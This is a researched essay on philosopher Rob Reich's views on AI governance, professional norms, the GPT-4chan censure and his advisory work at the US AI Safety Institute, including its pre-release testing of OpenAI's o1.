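# Rob Reich on AI governance, professional norms and AI risk

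## Reich's career and the argument of "System Error"

Rob Reich is an American political philosopher at Stanford University who studies how democracies can live with private power, first in schooling and philanthropy and, since the late 2010s, in digital technology and artificial intelligence. Outside his field he is best known for *System Error* (2021), a book about the technology industry written with the computer scientist Mehran Sahami and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein. In 2024 and 2025 he was a senior advisor at the US AI Safety Institute, a small federal body that tested AI models. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California picked him for a four-person group advising the state on AI oversight (Pinney 2026, *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group*). He is often confused with Robert Reich, the former US Secretary of Labor, and the Stanford Daily,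 which published Pinney's article, printed his first name as Robert.

Reich studied philosophy at Yale, taught sixth grade in Houston from 1992 to 1994, then earned a doctorate in education and a master's degree in philosophy at Stanford. According to his curriculum vitae (Reich 2026), he joined the Stanford faculty in 1998, became a full professor in 2015 and has held a chair in the social ethics of science and technology since 2023. In early writing such as *Bridging Liberalism and Multiculturalism in American Education* (2002) and several articles on homeschooling, he argued that parents' authority over schooling has limits and that the state should regulate parents who teach at home.

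Reich then turned to philanthropy, as both a critic and a practitioner. He co-directed Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society from 2008 to 2025. In 2012 he helped found GivingTuesday, the annual campaign for charitable donations, and from 2013 to 2018 he served on the board of GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their results. He was faculty director of Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society from 2015 to 2023. He was also an associate director of its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) from 2018 to 2023, and returned to that post in 2026.

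Reich's move to technology began with a worry about students. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Reich (2025) recalled undergraduates of the early 2010s leaving the social sciences and humanities for computer science in record numbers. Many arrived at 17 or 18 having already chosen the major, which then led them to a start-up or a large technology company with little thought about policy. Reich had no technical training, so he teamed up with Sahami, who taught the introductory computer science class, the largest on campus, and with Weinstein, who had served in the Obama White House. Sahami had been an engineer at Google, and the radio station WYSO (2021) introduced him as one of the inventors of email spam filtering. The three developed a course on ethics, public policy and technological change, which Stanford HAI's *Rebooting the System* (2021) ranked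 among the university's most popular for undergraduates. The course led to the book and to online classes for people already working in the industry, and from there Reich turned to AI safety.

Three terms from that field recur in his later work. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model behaves dangerously or has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave or help with harm.

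### Philanthropy as private power

*Just Giving*, which Reich published in 2018, is the best guide to what he later asked of technology companies. In it he treats a large gift as an exercise of power, where most people see only generosity. An unelected billionaire who pays for a new kind of school in a hundred towns has made a decision that those towns would otherwise have made through elected boards.

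The public also pays for part of the gift. When the book came out, an American in the top income tax bracket of 37 percent who itemized deductions could save $370 in taxes by giving $1,000 to charity. Someone who took the standard deduction, as most households do, saved nothing by making the same gift. So the largest subsidies go to the causes that the richest donors prefer.

Private foundations also face little accountability. A firm that sells things nobody wants loses its customers, and a politician can lose an election. A foundation has neither customers nor voters, its grantees have a strong incentive to flatter it, and the law lets it exist forever.

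Defenders of philanthropy usually reply by appealing to pluralism. They argue that many private donors, each with their own ideas, keep the state from deciding everything and pay for causes that no majority would support. Reich accepts part of this argument but objects that the rich do most of the choosing, which makes it an odd sort of pluralism. He doesn't want to abolish foundations, though, because they can fund long experiments in social policy. Firms avoid such experiments because they are unprofitable, and officials avoid them because the results arrive after the next election. If an experiment works, a democratic government can adopt or reject it. On this view, private power is tolerable as long as public institutions make the final decision. Reich made an earlier version of the case in Boston Review in 2013, and it drew fourteen published responses, according to his own list.

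### Optimization and who chooses the target

In *System Error*, the private power belongs to engineers and their investors. Reich, Sahami and Weinstein begin with what they call the optimization mindset, the habit of treating social questions as problems of maximizing a measurable target. In engineering, this method means writing down an objective function *f* that scores every possible design *x*, listing the resources and constraints, and looking for the permitted *x* with the highest *f(x)*, revising the constraints as data come in. Farrell and Weyl (2021) lay out these steps in *Can Big Tech Serve Democracy?*, their review of the book for Boston Review, and credit the method with real successes, including Google's search engine. The later steps are technical, but choosing *f* requires a judgment about what is worth having, which no amount of computing power can make.

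The excerpt that Time published in September 2021 opens with the example of Soylent, a powder that replaces meals. Rob Rhinehart, a software engineer, invented it in 2013 after deciding that shopping, cooking and washing up were an inefficient way to feed himself. Soylent scores very well if *f* counts only nutrients, money and minutes, but that leaves out other reasons people eat, such as pleasure, company and keeping up the customs they grew up with.

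One way a target can go wrong is by being a poor proxy, a number that stands in for an aim without tracking it. Facebook's stated mission was to build community and bring people closer together, which nobody knows how to measure, so the company measured growth in users instead. Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president, wrote in an internal memo in 2016 that anything that let the company connect more people more often was "de facto good". But the number of users could keep rising while hate speech and false stories spread and users lost privacy, because the metric didn't measure those harms.

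When the aim itself is doubtful, efficiency makes matters worse. Frank Rose's Wall Street Journal review, *After the Disruption* (2021), retells the book's story of Joshua Browder, a Stanford student who had many parking tickets and admitted he probably deserved them. He built a chatbot that learned which excuses get tickets thrown out and gave each user the best one, whether or not the user had parked illegally.

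Pursuing a good target can also conflict with other goods, an outcome *System Error* calls a "success disaster". Farmers once needed 55 days to raise a chicken for slaughter and now need 35, but this productivity gain has brought methane emissions, heart disease and a higher risk of animal viruses reaching people. The pattern predates software, and Stanford Magazine's *Whose Web Is It Anyway?* (2022) highlights the book's account of the Ford Pinto. Ford executive Lee Iacocca demanded that the car be priced under $2,000 and weigh no more than 2,000 pounds. Both targets were reasonable, but Ford met them by skipping safety checks. The car tended to catch fire when hit from behind, and the company calculated that lawsuits would cost less than the repair.

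This would matter little if it stayed small, since nobody has to drink Soylent, but venture capital is one reason it grows. Andreessen Horowitz helped Browder turn the chatbot into a company, DoNotPay, which had raised nearly $28 million by the time of Rose's review. "System Error" compares Browder with Aaron Swartz, another former Stanford student, who co-founded Reddit and cared a great deal about what technology was for. Silicon Valley celebrates Browder but has largely forgotten Swartz. Federal prosecutors charged Swartz over downloading millions of scholarly papers, apparently to release them for free, and he killed himself at 26 while facing up to 50 years in prison.

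Once a product is widely used, the goal its makers chose for it affects everyone. "System Error" argues that Facebook sets the rules of expression for more than three billion people when it decides what to remove and whom to ban, and that Google determines what most internet users can find when it decides what to index.

From this they conclude that democratic institutions should choose the goals. If engineers are choosing values for everybody, then somebody else should have a say, but it needn't be a legislature. Customers might leave for a rival, or a company might consult its users. The argument therefore also depends on their claim that the largest technologies have become universal and unavoidable, so that leaving is no remedy. The case for public rules is strong where that is true, as it nearly is for a dominant search engine, but a good deal weaker where people can switch easily, as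 they say of Soylent.

Some people in the industry would rather leave the choice to a ruler. Reich once attended a private dinner in Silicon Valley where founders, investors and researchers discussed creating a new state designed to maximize scientific and technical progress. He asked whether it would be a democracy. Someone answered that it would need a beneficent technocrat instead: "Democracy is too slow, and it holds science back." "System Error" rejects that conclusion but takes the point about speed seriously enough that its excerpt in The Atlantic was titled "Democracy Is Losing Its Race With Disruption".

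Most of the remedies in *System Error* aim to make government better at regulating technology. Asked in an interview with The Browser to describe the book in ten words, Reich said "Reenergizing democratic institutions through the sensible regulation of Big Tech." He and his co-authors want to bring back bodies such as the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. They also want technologists to consider ethics in what they build, and voters to remove politicians who fail to protect them. Their proposals on online speech are more specific. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, quotes proposals for laws against mob-style trolling of journalists and for slowing the spread of posts that fail an internal fact-check.

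### Reviews and objections

Reviewers mostly accepted *System Error*'s account of the problems but doubted its solutions. In *What went wrong with Big Tech*, written for the New York Times, Swisher (2021) found the book a well-written but superficial primer that crams facial recognition, self-driving cars, privacy and hate speech into one volume and leaves a single short chapter for solutions. Rose thought most of the fixes were too high-minded and general to inspire confidence, though he called spelling out what needs fixing an important service.

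Rose also thought "System Error" was too hard on technologists, since Google employees had spoken up about harassment on YouTube and researchers at Facebook had tried in vain to stop the news feed from promoting toxic posts. This is a fair objection to the book's first premise. If engineers see the harm and their managers overrule them, the problem is less how engineers think than what owners reward. The book offers a possible reply, since it also describes how companies use "objectives and key results", a management system from the chipmaker Intel, to tie engineering targets to profit. But that reply would attribute to the business model much of what the book blames on the mindset.

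The Free Beacon's reviewer objected on free speech grounds, arguing that American government has no business policing expression outside strict bounds and that the line between hate speech and creative expression is harder to draw than the authors suggest. This objection is more fundamental than a complaint about a short last chapter because, if the reviewer is right, a democratic majority isn't entitled to make some of the choices the authors would give it. The First Amendment limits how far their case for public control of a platform's rules can go, and speech is where they most want to apply it.

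Farrell and Weyl criticize the book most forcefully, though they think it explains better than its rivals how Silicon Valley went wrong, and they call its reforms uniformly thoughtful. They doubt that the reforms are politically feasible. The book opens with the storming of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, presenting democratic institutions as close to failure, and then proposes to give those same institutions a large and delicate new task. Americans disagree about what the problems are as well as how to weigh values against one another. For instance, they disagree about whether racism is a matter of individual preferences or of how society is arranged, and better-informed legislators won't resolve that. Under such conditions, Farrell and Weyl write, the large institutional fixes are practically impossible to carry out, and the hope that citizens will vote out bad politicians is "sketched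 out in light pencil."

Farrell and Weyl's counterexample is Taiwan. In March 2014, students protesting against a trade deal with China occupied the national legislature for 24 days, and half a million people rallied in support. The government gave way and brought in Audrey Tang, a programmer who had helped run the protesters' communications. Tang later became digital minister and set up online platforms where citizens work toward agreement on contested laws. The political fight led to better technology policy. Farrell and Weyl acknowledge that officials have used the platforms for only a small range of issues, that the results don't bind legislators, and that they themselves are far from having a complete answer. Their objection still holds against *System Error* as written, because the book gives good reasons why democratic institutions should choose but very little explanation of how institutions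 in their present condition would come to do so.

Reich did not address the review in his 2025 talk to the researchers, but one of his arguments bears on it. He argued that lagging behind the technical frontier is a feature of democracy, because regulators do better to wait until a technology has matured and spread. He pointed to European legislation and the new government AI safety institutes as the start of perhaps a decade in which policymakers would be ready to act. This is a decent answer to the dinner guests who found democracy too slow, but a weaker one to Farrell and Weyl, who doubt whether American politics can produce such laws at all.

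### "Democratizing" AI and the shape of AI companies

Reich had begun to make the same argument about AI by the time the book appeared. In a 2021 essay for Boston Review, summarized in Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich*, he objected to leaving critical questions to AI scientists who answer to corporate leaders, and argued that the frontier of AI science should be in universities.

Technology companies often say they are democratizing AI. Reich attacks this as a misuse of the word, according to the hosts' notes to his episode of the podcast Pretrained. The industry usually means wider access, such as a cheap or free chatbot or a model that anyone can download. In political theory, to democratize something is to share control over it, so that the people who live with a decision have some part in making it. Access can grow enormously without any change in control. Facebook gave three billion people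 accounts but kept control of the rules, and a company could give everyone on earth a frontier model while deciding alone what the model will refuse to do and when to replace it. Downloadable models fall in between, since users can alter their own copies but have no say in whether the company releases a dangerous one.

His other complaint is about how the companies are set up. The hosts say that on the same episode Reich criticized the "corporate-form gymnastics" behind OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh against shareholder returns. He also indicted his own employer, Stanford, as the world's most successful nonprofit.

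OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In December 2024 it proposed a structure that would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder making charitable grants. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, the attorneys general of California and Delaware rejected the plan and forced the company to write the nonprofit's mission into the new corporation's charter and give that mission legal precedence. Whitmer considers this a significant win for safety and oversight but regrets that the nonprofit gave up exclusive control over artificial general intelligence, the very capable AI that the company set out to build. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promising to keep "a close eye" on whether OpenAI sticks to its charitable mission.

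A charter of this kind constrains directors and makes a company easier to hold to its word than speeches alone would. But it gives the public little means of enforcing it. Delaware law lets only shareholders above a certain stake sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose. Everyone else depends on a state attorney general choosing to act, and *Just Giving* found that people affected by a large foundation's decisions are in roughly the same position.

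## AI governance as law joined to professional norms

Reich thinks controlling AI takes more than legal tools such as charters and attorneys general. In his 2025 talk to AI safety researchers, he said he prefers the phrase "AI governance" to "AI ethics" or "AI policy" because it covers two kinds of work that depend on each other. Governments make law, policy and regulation and can force people to comply, while professions develop their own standards, norms and responsibilities. A professional norm is a rule of conduct that members of a profession expect of one another and enforce through reputation, publication and employment. "AI policy" would cover only the government's part. Reich didn't say what is wrong with "AI ethics", though ethics alone can't force anyone to comply.

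His example is a law requiring digital watermarks, hidden signals that let software recognize text or images as machine-made. A legislature could pass such a law in one sentence, but somebody would then have to decide how the signal works, how much cropping or rewording it must survive, and how often a detector may mistake a person's work for a machine's. Lawmakers lack the expertise for this, and Reich adds that writing technical standards isn't their role anyway. He calls the law "functionally inert" if the profession has no standard for it to rely on. A company could then comply with a signal that anyone can strip out, and a court would struggle to say it had failed.

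The example is convincing about who has the knowledge, but it omits the option of governments hiring experts to write standards, as they do for drugs and aircraft. The US AI Safety Institute, where Reich had just worked, was partly an attempt to do this for model testing. Still, these experts come from the profession and bring its idea of good work with them, so the state of the profession matters either way. Reich considers the AI profession too immature to supply reliable standards. He wants to build up its norms and hoped to use the institute as a "bully pulpit" for doing so.

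### The immaturity claim

In a June 2022 interview with Stanford HAI, Reich compared AI science to a "late-stage teenager" who has discovered great powers before developing the judgment to handle them. Computer science became a university subject only in the 1950s and 1960s, and he reckoned that its graduates became socially powerful only in the 2000s. Medicine has had far longer to develop its safeguards. Every hospital has an ethics committee, and anyone who wants to experiment on people first needs approval from an institutional review board. A person who invents a drug in a garage can't test it on people unless the Food and Drug Administration approves a trial. An AI developer, Reich said, could train a model, put it to use and share it with anyone without asking permission.

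The field does have written rules. AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, has a code of professional ethics adapted from the Association for Computing Machinery's, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found similar expectations at many professional societies and nonprofits. So the claim that the field is immature holds only for enforcement. A doctor who loses a license has to stop practicing, but a computing professional who ignores the Association for Computing Machinery's advice to "avoid harm" can go on building models.

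Age also explains less of biomedicine's maturity than Reich suggests. Biomedicine owes part of that maturity to scandals and the laws that followed them. Congress required review boards in 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Reich himself cites Tuskegee as a warning that it often takes a scandal to make a profession act, and he would like AI scientists to act before they have one.

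Reich's evidence about the field's priorities comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In March 2025 he said that fewer than 10 percent of its 2023 and 2024 papers mention safety or security in the abstract, while the overwhelming majority concern making models more capable. He called this "a terrible allocation of human talent". A word search is a crude measure, because it counts a paper on road safety and misses one on a model's internal workings if the abstract uses neither word. It is also unclear what the right share would be. But the figure suggests that safety was a minority interest at NeurIPS, and this matters to Reich because AI researchers earn their reputations there. He urged technically skilled listeners to run for the boards of NeurIPS and ICML, a similar conference, and change what the field rewards. He thought it would be a mistake for government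 to give such societies orders.

### The CRISPR comparison

Reich's favorite model for AI is how biologists handled CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes. As he told the story in 2025, Jennifer Doudna, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the method, had a nightmare a few months after her discovery in which Hitler asked her about it. In the morning she called the other leading researchers, they held an emergency meeting, and six months later they published a call for a voluntary ban on using CRISPR on human embryos. When the Chinese researcher He Jiankui used it on embryos anyway, no conference would let him speak and no journal would publish him. China eventually imprisoned him, "although for separate reasons". Reich then asked whether anyone could name an AI developer who had broken no law but had violated a widely understood norm and suffered professionally for it, and said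 he was still waiting for an answer.

Several details of this story are wrong. Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier published the method in 2012. The Los Angeles Times (2017), drawing on Doudna's book, dates the dream to 2014 and the meeting, at an inn in the Napa Valley, to January 2015. *A Prudent Path Forward for Genomic Engineering and Germline Gene Modification* (Greely and others, 2015) came out of the meeting and appeared in Science on March 19, about two months later.

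Doudna and her co-authors also asked for less than Reich remembers. They strongly discouraged anyone from using edited embryos to make babies while society debated it, but they encouraged laboratory research. A commentator for the Center for Genetics and Society, in *A Tipping Point on Human Germline Modification?*, found them more permissive than the scientists who had just published a similar statement in Nature. Doudna's group also noted that countries with advanced biology already banned or tightly regulated the reproductive use of edited embryos, so the scientists were adding their authority to existing law.

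Scientists also did not exclude He Jiankui at once. On November 28, 2018, he told a packed summit on genome editing in Hong Kong that he was "proud" of his work, according to Dawn's *Science conference slams 'deeply disturbing' baby gene-editing claim* (2018). He cancelled a second talk the next day, and the organizers called him irresponsible. Years later he spoke at a bioethics event at the University of Kent, where he refused to discuss the experiment, according to BioNews.

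The most important error concerns the prison sentence. On December 30, 2019, a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him about $430,000. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that the court convicted him for the embryo editing itself, the same act his fellow scientists condemned. Prosecutors also showed that his team had forged an ethics review certificate.

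This weakens the comparison as Reich uses it. Reich wants an example of an AI developer who broke a norm without breaking the law, but He Jiankui, his biomedical example, broke both, and the state imposed the heaviest penalty. The case is much better evidence for Reich's two-part definition of governance. Scientists had agreed on what was wrong, the medical system required an approval that He Jiankui could get only by forgery, and a court was able to act.

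Even this norm is under commercial pressure. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) profiles Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting. Two earlier start-ups have closed, one because it ran out of money and the other because its founders quarreled. The 2015 authors allowed research, so working on the technique doesn't in itself break the norm. But reputation is a weak restraint on people whose money comes from investors, and AI companies have far more investors than embryo editors do.

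### Three attempts in 2022

Reich had already tried to create norms of this kind in AI, and three of his attempts came within about five weeks in 2022. On May 17, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a review board for foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Reich wrote it with the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and two others. At the time, developers had very different release policies. Meta favored open release, OpenAI let the public use its models only through a service it controlled, and Google and DeepMind published only papers about their largest models. Reich and his co-authors thought it unwise for each developer to decide alone, since one unsafe release could harm everybody and competition pushed all developers to hurry.

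The board would have worked case by case. A developer would announce which models it could share and which research it most wanted. A researcher would reply with two or three pages on the planned study, the access it required and its risks. At least three reviewers, one of them the developer, would assess the plan. The board would then recommend an answer, and the developer would make the final decision. The authors expected general norms to emerge from many such decisions, much as common law grows out of court rulings. They presented the board as a way to democratize AI in Reich's sense, by sharing decisions as well as access.

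That description is generous, because the developer had the final say. A company could have overruled the board with no consequence beyond having to do so openly. The plan also covered only access for researchers, not the release of products to the public. The authors defended the developers' place on the board as pragmatic, since a board without them might achieve little. In 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, again including Liang, still described "widespread disagreement" about openly released models. By then President Biden had ordered a federal agency to report on the question.

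An episode less than three weeks after the proposal tested the field's norms. On June 3 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, revealed that he had trained a language model on a notoriously racist 4chan message board. The Gradient (2022) reported that bots running on the model, which he called GPT-4chan, posed as people and wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board in a few days. Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where people downloaded it over 1,400 times before the company disabled it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", Fortune (2022) reported.

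On June 21 Liang and Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment. They accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but saw no reasonable case for deploying it in disguise on a message board. They wrote that Kilcher's actions "deserve censure". The statement had 360 signatures by July 5, and AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* lists OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta among the signatories' employers. Liang and Reich asked people only to sign and proposed no penalty.

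Kilcher called the project a prank, argued that users of the board expected bots and foul language, and kept asking his critics for one concrete instance of harm. Andrey Kurenkov, writing in The Gradient, compared this to releasing a malware toolkit and pointing out days later that nobody had yet shown any damage. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* criticized the statement as "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" against a single independent researcher. The complaint has some merit, because Liang and Reich opened by admitting that the field lacked shared norms for deploying models, so they were trying to establish a rule and punish a breach of it at the same time. An OpenAI employee also risks much less by censuring a YouTuber than by censuring OpenAI.

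Kilcher's career does not seem to have suffered. He was already chief technology officer of DeepJudge, a legal search company he had co-founded, and he still held that post when it raised $10.7 million in 2024, according to Venture Kick's *DeepJudge secures USD 10.7M in oversubscribed Seed round to revolutionize legal search* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *DeepJudge Raises $41 Million to Bolster Legal Research Platform* (2025) reports that the company raised another $41.2 million the following year. Meanwhile, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a safety researcher and one of the first to object to the model, received a stream of transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned.

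The affair is nearly an answer to Reich's question. Hundreds of peers publicly censured a developer over research ethics, which is a professional penalty of a sort. But the norm wasn't yet widely understood, and the penalty was small. Reich evidently doesn't count it as an answer either, since he was still asking the question almost three years after he helped write the statement.

In the Stanford HAI interview, published the day after the statement, Reich called for a code of responsible conduct, with starting points from medicine and human rights. Developers would check a model for harm to marginalized groups before releasing it, get consent before scraping personal data from the internet, and accept limits on facial recognition in public places. He wanted prominent AI scientists to speak up for the code, as Doudna had done for restraint with CRISPR, and he wanted review boards and outside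 auditors to support it. He was unimpressed by individual companies' codes, because a practice that one company gives up can continue at another.

Reich had a working example on his own campus. A Stanford HAI pilot project required anyone seeking its grants to go through an ethics and society review, with a panel drawn from fields such as anthropology, medicine and philosophy. Researchers who skip the review get no money, which gives it leverage that the proposed board and the GPT-4chan statement both lacked, though a company that funds its own research can ignore it.

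A writer for The Bulwark found Reich's general case compelling in *How AI Is Being Transformed by 'Foundation Models'*. The writer argued that peer norms can deter misconduct where law is weak and could allow time for better laws, though they are no guarantee against bad actors. Reich continued to press his case at a Silicon Valley dinner that Parr described in *An A.I. Code of Ethics*, urging the industry to adopt an ethical code quickly, for its own sake as well as society's.

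### Employers, licenses and borders

Professional societies have little power over the companies that build frontier models. NeurIPS can reject a paper, but an engineer can have a good career at one of these companies without publishing, and the employer decides what to build and when to release it. Reich's indirect reply is that researchers get their status from the societies, and that a norm accepted by the whole field would still apply when an engineer changes employers. That should have some effect, since companies compete for people who care what their peers think, but it gives little protection to an engineer whose manager sets a tight deadline for safety checks.

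The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma would protect that engineer by law. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes compulsory licenses for engineers who build commercial AI products. As a warning, she cites the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out in 2020 to diagnose Covid-19 or predict its course, some within four weeks. Researchers later found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and judged hardly any fit for use with patients.

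*Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) explains how licensing would work. Congress or the states would require the license, and a body of AI engineers would set the entry requirements, write the code of conduct and decide what counts as building AI. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a professional tribunal, which could fine the engineer or revoke the license. People harmed by bad engineering could sue for malpractice. An engineer told to skip a safety check could then refuse, much as a surgeon can refuse a hospital administrator, and a company that insisted would risk being sued itself.

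The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard while the field is young and its members disagree about good practice. Sharma argues that these are reasons to professionalize, because compulsion would force the field to mature. Crude minimum standards would come first and better ones later, as in other professions. Reich relies more on persuasion by eminent scientists and on reform from inside the professional societies. But his own example from biomedicine fits Sharma's view better, because it depended heavily on Congress and a Chinese court.

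Licensing also has weaknesses. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor who studies licensing boards, argues in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* that the boards are slow to adapt to technology and limit the public's access to valuable services. Her criticism challenges Sharma's case for professional bodies, which Sharma favors partly because she expects them to update standards faster than regulators can. Sharma accepts that licensed professions may restrict competition, and she recommends safeguards. The license might also not have applied to Kilcher, since he gave GPT-4chan away and ran no advertisements on the video. When hundreds of people work on one frontier model, a tribunal would have trouble deciding whose license to revoke.

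Norms may also diverge between countries. A listener at the 2025 talk described He Jiankui as a man who had no idea why the world was appalled, and feared that leaving China out of discussions would produce two sets of standards and something like an arms race. Reich replied that He Jiankui had done postdoctoral research at Stanford and had been an active member of the international field. On the broader worry, Reich admitted he had nothing "particularly novel or interesting" to say. He said that if geopolitics keeps governments from discussing AI safety as a shared science, people outside government must make sure those discussions happen somewhere.

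Embryo editing is somewhat encouraging on this point, since Chinese scientists joined in the condemnation and a Chinese court enforced the norm. The start-ups now testing that norm are American.

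## Reich at the US AI Safety Institute, 2024–2025

On April 16, 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Reich senior advisor to the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The institute was a new unit of NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and technical standards for the Commerce Department. The role gave Reich a chance to work on both public rules and professional norms for AI from inside government. Raimondo also made Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, head of AI safety.

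Stanford paid for Reich to work at the institute during his sabbatical, at no cost to the government. American law lets an outside body, often a university or a foundation, fund a full-time federal employee in this way. Reich told his 2025 audience of safety researchers that he found the law "rather strange". The arrangement is also in tension with *Just Giving*, because it let a rich private institution decide, in a small way, who would work on public business. But the institute had little money to hire anyone. Congress had never authorized it or given it a budget, so the department ran it on what Reich called "couch change". He was roughly the fifth person to join, and 20 to 25 people came to a staff retreat that summer. When someone there thanked the team for passing up better pay in industry, Reich objected. He told them they were working on the century's most consequential technology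 in the legitimate institutions of a democracy, and that he didn't see why anyone would prefer a start-up.

Reich's official task was to advise the institute and lead its engagement with civil society, according to his staff page, NIST's *Robert Reich* (2024). In an interview, Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024), he explained that most technical experts on AI work for AI companies, so the institute had to make a deliberate effort to hear from nonprofits, universities and professional associations. It already had a consortium of more than 200 organizations it could consult. As a philosopher, he also hoped to help colleagues think about trade-offs, such as whether insisting on safety slows innovation or creates the trust that innovation needs.

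It is hard to tell what came of this. In the 2025 talk, Reich named no civil society group whose advice had changed a test or a guideline, and the staff page describes only what he would do, not what he did. Christiano was responsible for the tests, and Mark Latonero, another of Raimondo's appointees, headed international engagement. Reich said that he helped launch an international network of similar institutes and that he argued for keeping such bodies out of partisan politics. Otherwise, the institute's published work is better credited to the institute as a whole than to him.

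Reich left on January 17, 2025, the Friday before Donald Trump's inauguration. He had seriously considered staying, but he didn't know what would happen to the institute and wanted the rest of his sabbatical for other projects.

### What the institute did

The institute grew out of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Reich says these included giving the government access to new models before release, mainly to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute around the time of the first international AI summit, in Britain. The institute could test a model and tell the developer what it found, but it was not a regulator and could not stop a release.

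Reich divides the institute's work into the science of AI safety, the testing of frontier models, and the spread of good practice at home and abroad. The science was mostly about measurement. Reich complained that each company made up its own exercises, called them red teaming and put them on its website. The institute wanted tests that others could repeat with the same results.

In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its command of several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, according to NIST's fact sheet *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*. On November 20, 2024, the US institute issued final guidance on synthetic content, covering AI-generated fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse material. The watermarking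 law Reich gives as an example would need this kind of technical groundwork, though every measure in the guidance is voluntary.

On August 29, 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models for testing before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and its British counterpart then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They shared their findings on o1 with OpenAI before the model came out on December 5. NIST posted a public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, on December 18.

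To evaluate o1's hacking ability, the American testers used 40 challenges from public competitions in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden string of text. They gave the model a Linux computer with security software, up to 100 messages per attempt, and ten attempts at each challenge. It solved 45 percent of the challenges at least once, while the best of the earlier models used for comparison solved 35 percent. In biology and software development, o1 did about as well as those models.

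In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) caution that they had limited time and that this early version of o1 had trouble using its tools, so ordinary users might get better results than the tests showed. The technical report gives o1 a success rate of 46 percent on the British institute's "apprentice" challenges, but the public summary gives 36 percent.

The institute set up a task force to spread good practice at home, with experts from the Defense and Energy departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies. Its main achievement abroad was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Raimondo announced the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United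 Kingdom and the United States. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content.

### Why companies let the government test their models

Reich took no part in negotiating the voluntary commitments, but he doubts that the negotiations were difficult. People inside the companies knew how fast the models were improving and how others might misuse them. Government testing might also reduce a company's liability, because after an AI disaster the company could point out that an official body had examined the model. Testing also let a company say that it was not the only judge of its own models. Anthropic soon did this in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, which cites the two governments' testing as part of the company's effort to work with outside experts.

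The companies may also have expected compulsory rules and wanted to show that voluntary ones work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) notes that the August agreements came amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial California bill.

If that were the main motive, companies should have left once Trump returned to office promising fewer rules, but Reich said in March 2025 that, as far as he knew, none had. OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with the government's testers that September, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements on May 5, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). OpenAI has even asked policymakers to give the testers more money. This is good evidence for Reich's view that testing serves the companies' own interests.

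The published tests of o1 are not evidence of what a company would do with bad news. The model scored about the same as models already on the market, so OpenAI gave up nothing by releasing it. If testers found, a week before a launch, that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the company would have to choose between losing sales to its rivals and ignoring the warning. The agreements would not settle the matter because, as Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, they are not legally binding.

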